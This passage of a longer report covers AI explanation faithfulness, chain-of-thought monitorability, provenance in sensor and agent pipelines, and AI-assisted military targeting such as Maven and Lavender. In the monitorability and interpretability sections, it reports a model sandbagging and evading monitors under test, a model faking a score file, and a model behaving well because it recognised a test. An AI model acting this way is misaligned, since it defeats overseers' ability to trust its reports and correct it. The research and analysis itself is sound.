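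Other tests measure whether the model needed the steps it wrote. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 88% on school mathematics problems.

A reader cannot easily tell the necessary steps from the others. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

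importance of a step = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, without it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on its probability of reaching the correct answer, but the second led it to correct a sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The models were small and worked mostly on mathematics, and no people took part, so an operator might be better or worse at picking out those steps.

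### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more favourable results from a different test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar cases. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

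For example, if predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. The researchers tested 18 models on cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, with other language models making the predictions. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those written for the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This is evidence against the view, shared by Herrewijnen and colleagues, that a model has no access to the process behind its answer.

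However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept it on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the model chose to swerve into the men.

This test has the same limit as the DARPA study in which radiologists learned to predict an algorithm's output, because a predictable label can still be wrong.

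### Declining monitorability

Developers also monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour, usually with software. Monitorability is how well a human or machine can detect misbehaviour from the text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also stressed that the findings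 come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The overview does not give a cause. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several general causes that researchers suspect, including training that penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, chains of thought accidentally leaking into the grading, and reasoning that the network does without writing it down. Its own experiments add badly specified training rewards to the list.

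Looped models run text through the same layers several times, so they do more unwritten calculation. Research on them gives mixed support to the concern about internal reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that extra loops reduced monitorability on engineering, logic and science questions but not consistently on health and safety questions.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that written reasoning can be uninformative even on tasks too hard for a model to do without it, though only in models with up to 31 billion weights and for harmless behaviour. Some researchers had hoped that reasoning would stay informative on such tasks. A military unit that relied on chains of thought would therefore have to test them again with each new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*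 (2026) proposes five indicators that developers could publish, which would give the unit a starting point for those tests.

### Reading the network instead of the text

Research on model internals avoids relying on what the model writes. Because no single unit need hold a whole feature, researchers look for patterns across many units. They describe the network's state at a given layer as a sum of such patterns, called sparse features because only a few are active at once:

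state ≈ a(1) · pattern(1) + a(2) · pattern(2) + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

Some of these patterns correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Circuit tracing then follows how active features influence one another as the model produces an answer. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace reasoning steps the model had not written down and rhymes it had planned in advance.

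In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the network's state h affects its final state, on average over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix J, which translates a state in the middle of the network into words:

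word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and softmax is the exponential formula that turns raw scores into fractions. The current state makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring words at some point, even if it never does.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test that asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This result shows that the pattern was part of the calculation, so it is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a chain of thought alone.

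Anthropic also used the lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a staged blackmail scenario while the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns for those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test.

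The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the network's activity, so a threat label could depend on activity the lens misses. The main results come from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of them on an open-weight model.

### What reaches the operator in time

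Chains of thought are too long to read during urgent decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. In Young's study, the median chain ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, those would take between two and a half and twelve minutes to read.

Software can read a chain of thought much faster than a person can. OpenAI now runs monitors whenever outside users let Astra operate tools. A similar monitor could hold back a doubtful threat label before it reached the operator's console. The operator would then have to trust the monitor as well, probably without knowing the reasons for its decisions.

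The Jacobian lens needs little calculation once J is known, but it requires access to the network's internal numbers and someone who can interpret a list of words. If the lens showed "airliner" when the system labelled an aircraft hostile, the operator would learn that the concept was active in the network, but not whether the aircraft was an airliner. Anthropic describes uses in research and auditing, and Herrewijnen and colleagues consider work on internals too complex for people without advanced expertise. The lens therefore helps operators mostly indirectly, for example when a developer uses it to find and remove a shortcut before the system enters service.

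### Reasons an operator can check

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's stated reasons as arguments to evaluate rather than as a record of its calculation. Suppose a model labels a contact as civilian and writes that a filed flight plan matches the contact's route and altitude. The operator can look up the flight plan, and a match is evidence that the contact is an airliner, even if the model based its label on something else.

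This is better suited to an operator trying to identify the aircraft than to an investigator who needs a faithful account of why the system classified it as hostile.

True reasons can still mislead if the model selects them to support its label. Suppose a model can cite any of ten independent facts about a contact, and each fact looks hostile for 20% of harmless aircraft. At least one fact will then look hostile for 89% of harmless aircraft (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the model could cite it as a true, checkable reason for a hostile label. An operator who confirmed that fact would learn very little about whether the aircraft was hostile. The operator also needs the facts that point the other way. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that a medical model list evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, much as in Miller's evaluative AI.

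The paper is an opinion paper and reports no experiment showing that people decide better this way. It cites research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, so an operator may accept a fluent reason without looking up the flight plan.

Herrewijnen and colleagues do not give up on faithfulness either. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is in some tension with their advice to treat explanations as arguments. Whether an explanation is faithful matters most to an operator when a check fails. If the flight plan turns out to belong to another aircraft and the explanation was faithful, the civilian label has lost its support. If the explanation was not faithful, the label may rest on other evidence, good or bad, that the operator has never seen.

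## Outputs passed from machine to machine, 2017 to 2026

A threat label is often the last in a series of machine-to-machine outputs, which are results formatted for another program, such as a score, a track record or a list of numbers. Each program passes on what the next one needs and discards the rest. Even a perfect explanation of the final program would cover only the last step, and the system may no longer contain the reason for the flag.

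### What each step leaves behind

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an aircraft 40 miles away, and two separate alert systems flag it. The details in the table are invented.

| Step | What it passes on | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echo strength by direction and distance | Signals its filters removed as rain or waves |
| Detector | "Object here" | Weaker echoes, and how narrowly this one passed the threshold |
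| Tracker | Track 4417: 300 knots, inbound, descending | A different way to join the points, in which two aircraft crossed |
| Classifier | Hostile, 0.80 | Civilian, 0.15, and the inputs that decided the label |
| Prioritiser | Second of 40 contacts | The 0.80, and why this contact outranks the others |
| Language model | "Probable hostile aircraft inbound, confirmed by a second system" | Which sensor the second system used |
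| Operator's screen | A red symbol and that sentence | Everything else |

The operator cannot trace how the label was produced from what the screen shows. If the tracker joined points from two different aircraft, it reported a descent that never happened. An attribution method applied to the classifier might then give "descending" as the main reason for the label. That would accurately describe the classifier's computation, but it would not reveal the tracker's mistake.

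Designers choose what to leave out of the data passed between machines, partly to save computing power and radio bandwidth. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) describes a design in which each sensor sends its measurements and a track number but can omit its own estimate of the track. The receiving program gets the raw positions but may not get the sensor's interpretation of them.

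Even the track number can cause errors. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes networks in which several sensors give different objects the same label, or one object carries several labels and the network counts it more than once. It addresses the shared labels by including a small piece of provenance, the identity of the sensor that first detected the object.

A fatal crash in 2018 involved this kind of loss. An Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, changed the label several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

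The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the path predictor normally used an object's earlier positions to work out where it was going, but stopped using them whenever the classifier changed the object's label. It also treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. The system could therefore detect someone moving steadily across the road but have no record of her movement when predicting her path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

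### One report counted twice

Lost provenance can change the probability of a threat without changing anything on the screen. Suppose that one contact in 100 is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and that each of the two alert systems flags hostile contacts ten times as often as harmless ones. If the systems make their errors independently, both alerts count:

odds = 1/99 × 10 × 10 = 100/99, a probability of about 50%

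If both systems rest on the same radar report, and the second merely repeats the first, only one alert counts:

odds = 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a probability of about 9%

The operator sees two alerts either way. In the shared-report case, there are about ten harmless contacts for every hostile one.

Engineers who combine sensor data have an exact rule for avoiding this error, which *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) sets out for probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question it becomes:

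combined odds = (odds from A × odds from B) / odds from what A and B share

Each system alone gives odds of 10/99. If they share only the prior, the divisor is 1/99 and the combined odds are 100/99. If they also share the radar report, the divisor is 10/99 and the combined odds are 10/99. A program can apply the rule only if it has a record of what the two systems share, so someone has to track the origin of every item that passes between them.

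Errors can also grow when messages travel in a circle, a problem that engineers call data incest. Suppose system A sends an alert to system B, which returns it in a different format, and A treats the returning message as new evidence. A's estimate of the probability of a threat rises from 9% to 50%, then to 91% after another trip, though the radar has reported nothing new.

Many real systems fall between these extremes, such as those that use the same radar but different software. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence a second agreeing report adds when each report is right 65% of the time. Measured on a logarithmic scale, it adds 53% as much as an independent report if the correlation between the reports' errors is 0.3, and 24% as much if the correlation is 0.6. If the second alert in the radar example added half as much evidence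 as an independent one, the probability of a hostile contact would be about 24%.

### Agents whose English drifted

An engineer can read a track number or a score and ask where it came from. But in 2017, researchers at Facebook reported an experiment in which the messages between programs stopped making ordinary sense.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built agents that negotiated in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to reward an agent for the items it obtained in negotiations with another agent. When they updated both agents this way, the agents' language diverged from human English.

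Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told reporters that agents can invent codewords. In his example, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, saying "the" five times might mean "I want five copies of this item". The agents' reward depended on the deal, not on whether a person could follow the conversation.

To limit the drift, the researchers updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original model, which had been trained to imitate people. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one update that trained the agent to imitate the human conversations. The resulting agents could negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were dealing with software. Some drift remained. The original model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the retrained one 5.86, where a lower score means that a model predicts human messages better.

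The paper appeared in June 2017, and alarming news stories followed in late July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of them, including a question in the Sun about whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how some outlets came to report that Facebook had shut the program down, when the researchers had only reprogrammed the agents. The researchers ended the agents' conversation because they wanted agents that could talk to people, not because they had lost control.

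The drift still matters for anyone who relies on message logs. The codewords were ordinary English words, so a check for non-English words would not have flagged them. An investigator who read "the" five times might dismiss it as a glitch and miss a request for five items.

### Messages made of numbers

More recent systems let language models exchange internal numbers instead of words. As a model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer. It uses this store, the KV cache, to look back at earlier text. Some systems send the cache to another model, while others, such as the one in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), send hidden states, the numbers that a layer outputs for each token.

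*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 systems of this kind, which are meant to preserve what a model discards when it writes a word, namely the other words it could have chosen and their probabilities. A single token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000, though much of that capacity may hold nothing useful. A vector passed to the next program could include the information that "airliner" was a close second to "hostile", which a one-word label would omit. The operator would still not see this, because people cannot read the vector.

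Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, F, to translate one model's cache for another:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

Passing caches between models was reportedly about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than sending text messages and 2.5 times as fast on average. For one pair of small models, an exchange took 1,596 milliseconds with text and 445 with caches. In the text exchange, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write its message, which averaged 80 tokens.

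Other papers report larger gains in speed. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) replaced Fu's 956-megabyte translator with a 13-megabyte one, and their method was 8.5 times as fast as text when the two models had read different material. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that blends two models' caches without training and reaches the first word of the answer 12.2 times as fast as with text. However, replacing the receiver's cache entirely with another model's reduced accuracy to roughly chance in nearly every pair.

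These comparisons favour vectors because the text messages were long. Fu's sender would take about a quarter of a second to produce a fixed 15-token message such as "hostile 0.80, civilian 0.15, source radar 2". A crew with a minute to decide could wait that long, though the delay would add up over hundreds of exchanges.

Better scores also do not prove that the receiver used the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. On standard science and mathematics questions, the receiver scored within 2.8 percentage points of its result with the right cache. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered the score by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from getting a normal-looking cache, whatever question it came from.

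The results were different when the receiver needed a fact that only the sender had. One model answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only about 24% of them when the cache lacked the fact. When given the cache for a different question, it answered that question instead about 64% of the time. In threat identification, if a program attached the cache for track 4418 to track 4417, the next program might label the wrong aircraft hostile, and the message would contain no words or track number for a person to check.

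In the same test, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of question-specific information through Fu's published translator. This does not necessarily contradict Fu's accuracy figures, because Rossi and colleagues point out that Fu's method requires both models to have the same text, and Cheng's test deliberately gave the fact to only one of them. But the result leaves open what the translator contributed to the higher scores.

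### Provenance records

The most direct way to prevent double counting is to attach a provenance record to each output. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes records that each list their parents, the records they came from. A program follows these links back until it reaches records with no parents, which it counts as the original sources. Five summaries of one claim therefore lead to one source. In the radar example, the screen could show "2 alerts, 1 source", and the operator would know that the second alert added no new evidence.

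*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites a disaster-response system from 2016 that tracked provenance to support accountability and later decisions, so provenance tracking is practical in at least some settings. It takes a lot of resources when sensors report many times a second. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) considers an exact solution infeasible for the tracks it studies, partly because the sensors would have to send a set of matrices every time a program combined their data.

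A record with missing links can be worse than none if people trust it. Two alerts with no listed parent look like they came from two sources, but *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) notes that several sets of evidence can fit the same visible reports. Even complete records don't guarantee independence, because two radars can both mistake the same flock of birds for an aircraft. Source labels also create a security risk. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave a message even when nothing authenticated the claim. An attacker who could write text into the system could therefore make a message more influential by attributing it to a trusted sensor.

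The program that receives the record also has to use it correctly. Shao and colleagues told four commercial models precisely how a set of reports depended on one another and asked for the resulting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports. With even prior odds and a single source that is right 65% of the time, this error would raise the probability from 65% to about 86%.

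Some models ignore information about sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted news reports as separate evidence despite a note that they shared a source. A provenance table worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but phi4 ignored both. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that could recognise when two papers came from the same clinical trial still gave them too much combined weight.

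Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. Shao's team tested this instruction on reports that shared a source label but contained independent errors. Opus and Sol followed it in all 744 cases and discarded good evidence, so their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Without the instruction, their answers were almost exactly right. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

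Engineers who have no provenance can use a cautious rule instead, of the kind that *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015) describes as robust but suboptimal. A common version takes a weighted average of the two systems' odds on a logarithmic scale:

combined odds = (odds from A)^w × (odds from B)^(1 − w), with w between 0 and 1

If two systems each give odds of 10/99, the combined odds are 10/99 whatever the weight. The operator would never see a false 50%, but would see 9% even when the alerts were independent and the chance of a threat really was 50%.

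### Uncertainty and plain language

Passing uncertainty forward would keep some of what the chain drops. Suppose the tracker reports a 60% chance that it joined the right points. The classifier calculates that the contact is 80% likely to be hostile if the track is right and 20% likely if it is wrong:

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.56

The operator would see 56% instead of 80%. This works only if every program reports probabilities that match how often it is right, and every later program accepts more than one version of events. With 40 contacts and several versions of each, the display could also become unreadable. This approach also doesn't prevent double counting. Two reports of 9% from the same radar, each correct on its own, still become 50% if the next program treats them as independent.

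Requiring programs to exchange plain-language messages would give investigators something to read. The 2017 study showed that training can keep agents close to English, but writing takes time, and short messages leave out alternatives. Liu describes a compromise that the field has largely adopted, in which agents use text where people need to oversee the result and vectors for intermediate messages to each other. This suits systems whose final answer a person can check, but it is less suitable for threat identification, where the operator may need an intermediate message to discover that two alerts rely on the same radar.

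Programs can send each other text and vectors together, as the agents in *HyLaT* (2026) do. The agents' attention patterns suggested that they exchanged information through the vectors, though the paper cautions that attention patterns are not causal explanations. If the information that determines an output is in the vectors, a person reading only the text will miss it, just as a person reading a chain of thought can miss what determined the answer.

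### Too many messages to read

Readable messages are of little use if nobody has time to read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 390 hours to read them. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

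An operator would need a summary too, and a language model can write one quickly. But the summary adds another opaque step to the chain. It cannot restore information that earlier programs dropped, and it can make the loss harder to notice. "Two alerts" is accurate whether or not the alerts share a radar report, but "confirmed by a second system" implies that they don't. If they do, the second wording could lead the operator to estimate 50% when the right figure is 9%.

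Designers can limit this risk by linking each sentence to the records behind it. An investigator would have time to follow those links, but an operator with a minute probably would not. The number of original sources is short enough to show beside the symbol. A simple program can count the sources from the provenance records, so the number does not depend on how the language model words its summary.

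## AI target identification in military operations, 2017 to 2026

Armed forces use long chains of programs to find and choose targets. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, helped US forces select targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American missiles hit a primary school on the first day of the war.

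Much of the evidence comes from journalists quoting anonymous officials, and some comes from the company that sells the software. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the school strike.

### From drone video to a map of targets

Project Maven's first task was to find objects in video, which people had been doing by eye. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme. She describes the programme's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, as an intelligence officer infuriated by poor record-keeping in earlier wars. He wanted to deliver AI straight to the people running operations. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir stepped in.

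In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson recalls that the early software struggled with objects as small as three pixels, so Microsoft, one of the suppliers, reduced the labels to two, people and vehicles. Experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The Pentagon had wanted software that could distinguish men, women and children, but an operator who saw the label "person" could not tell whether the system had ruled out a child or had no category for one. Manson stresses that this early case does not represent the current algorithms.

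Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These numbers are too old to describe the software used in 2026, but they show how an average can mislead an operator. If a quarter of the cases involved bad conditions and Maven was right in 30% of those, it must have been right in 70% of the rest. The 60% average would then have overstated its accuracy in bad conditions and understated it in all others.

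Manson dates much of the improvement to 2022, when American personnel searched for Russian equipment on Ukraine's behalf. They reported what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of interest" rather than "targets" because Washington did not want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it. Manson's sources told her that the Americans were far better than the Ukrainians at finding such launchers. This is some of the more concrete evidence of a benefit, but it comes from people involved in the effort and does not include a count of false reports.

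### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe an attack on a vehicle nearby. Maven's software detected the vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. The vehicle was carrying a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends who were driving him home from work. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

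The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. The public record does not show what the commander saw or asked before making that judgement. A saliency map would have highlighted the vehicle, whose presence nobody disputed. The software's opacity may have contributed to the judgement if the commander took the detection as a sign of hostility, but there is no evidence either way. The clearer effect of the software was that the commander had to make a decision during a raid that might not otherwise have arisen.

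### Somalia after December 2017

According to Manson, Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, the same month it reached Iraq and Syria. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis of US strikes there with Airwars and The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He concluded that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, he compared the periods before and after its introduction rather than strikes with and without it.

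A rise in deaths between two periods can have several causes. If, for example, 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before the software arrived and 50 strikes killed 25 afterwards, deaths would have more than doubled, but the average number of deaths per strike would be the same. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

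The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the US military has confirmed five. A critique on Hiiraan Online raises the concern that Airwars attributes other forces' strikes to the United States even when its sources do not directly implicate it. A broad count may therefore include deaths unrelated to Maven, and five confirmed deaths in almost two decades are too few to reveal a change. The analysis is a fair response to claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but it cannot show that Maven, let alone its opacity, made them more dangerous.

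Officials have rarely linked the software to particular strikes. According to Airwars, the first US official to do so publicly was Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in early 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether the software had identified the place where he died as a target.

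### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, rated people instead of objects. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct.

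One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. According to Abraham's sources, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone.

Checking that a marked person is male removes few errors if most of the people wrongly marked are men. Suppose that 10 of 100 names are wrong and eight of those ten are men. The check removes two names and leaves eight errors among 98, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

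The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would settle much of this dispute, but these logs are not public.

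If Abraham's sources are right, opacity was only part of the problem. Officers did not know why Lavender had marked a person, but the army had also decided they did not need to know, and a 20-second review would have left little time to read an explanation. The sources also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. That policy would have put civilians at risk even if every identification had been correct.

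### What a Maven operator accepts

Manson compares the Maven Smart System to "Google Earth for war". The operator sees a map with white dots, each with information such as coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. The US military has more than 25,000 accounts across all its combatant commands. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. The software can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions needed.

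According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. These daily figures measure capacity, not the number of strikes. The number of feeds does not show how many bear on a particular target, so an operator could not infer from it that several sources support that target.

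Accounts differ on what the language models do. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. The two reports may describe the same output at different stages, since a point of interest can become a target once people approve it. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which the models scan and summarise documents.

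Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came around to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little of why the system had flagged each one. This is the clearest description of an operator acting on unexplained flags in Maven, but it is one person's experience and does not include how many of the flags were wrong. If nearly all were right, his trust was reasonable, but he would still have had trouble picking out the wrong ones.

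Clicking "accept" on a potential target is not an order to fire. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, and Albergotti found no indication that the military or Palantir wants to remove people from the process altogether. Manson objects that the steps before that call now move so fast that people are losing the ability to verify them. A commander may have the final say, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, but still rely on a target that five people accepted, each assuming that someone else had checked it.

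### Eighty-six seconds per decision

War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, carried an essay with a widely quotable calculation about the first day of the war. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so each decision had

86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds

The arithmetic is correct only if one person or team makes every decision, one after another, and nobody starts before the day begins. A more general formula is

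review time per target = reviewers × hours each works / targets

The table applies it to three cases. The staffing in the second row is invented. The third row assumes 12-hour days and uses a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that one person did the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks.

| Case | Targets | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working for 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
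| 20 reviewers working 12 hours each | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| Sankar's one planner, over 14 days | 2,000 | 5 minutes |

Much of the review probably happened in parallel and in advance. Former military officials told Albergotti that fixed sites usually come from a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People then review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, describes a process involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, among others. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target.

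Eighty-six seconds would be a fair average time per target if a single commander had personally approved all 1,000 targets within that day, but no report establishes that anyone did. The figure is not a measurement of how long anyone had.

The evidence for haste is stronger than the evidence for that number. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had squeezed work into much less time than it normally took, and that Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes. Central Command told Manson that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds.

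Manson points out that a thousand targets in a day need not be the result of AI. Sankar, an executive promoting his company's product, says the 2003 invasion of Iraq also involved about a thousand targets, but 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning for them. If he is right, the software mainly shortened the preparation, which is when an outdated entry on a target list is easiest to catch.

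### The options a commander never sees

A person who can reject any target on the screen can still choose only from the targets shown there. An essay in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap", in which software that sorts and ranks information determines in advance which options a commander will consider.

In a hypothetical case, a commander can disable a naval base by destroying a command building beside a school, a radar on an empty hill, or a fuel depot outside the town. Software ranks the three options by military effect and available weapons, but displays only the top two, the command building and the depot. The commander compares them carefully and picks the depot, never learning that striking the radar would have put nobody at risk. A faithful explanation of why each displayed option scored well would not have revealed the radar option. The commander would need to know how the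 ranking works and to see some of the options left off the display.

Human staff have always filtered the options that commanders see, but a commander can ask an officer why one is missing. When a neural network has learned how to rank the options, there may be no readable reason for an omission. A ranking based on a short published formula could be easier to question than tired staff. Whether commanders can find out why an option is missing therefore depends on how designers build the ranking, not on automation alone.

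A ranking also cannot reflect facts that are missing from its data feeds. The essay gives the example of a militant commander in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him might be lawful but still destroy the talks.

The essay proposes using AI to argue against each recommended target before anyone approves it, which could raise some of the missing considerations. It acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and warns that opacity makes it harder to learn from mistakes. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. They would be unable to do the same for a target that software had nominated through a process nobody can trace.

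The essay makes these arguments without documenting a case in which a ranking hid a better option. The strongest evidence that rankings matter in practice comes from officials who told Bloomberg that the Iranian school was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day.

### The school in Minab

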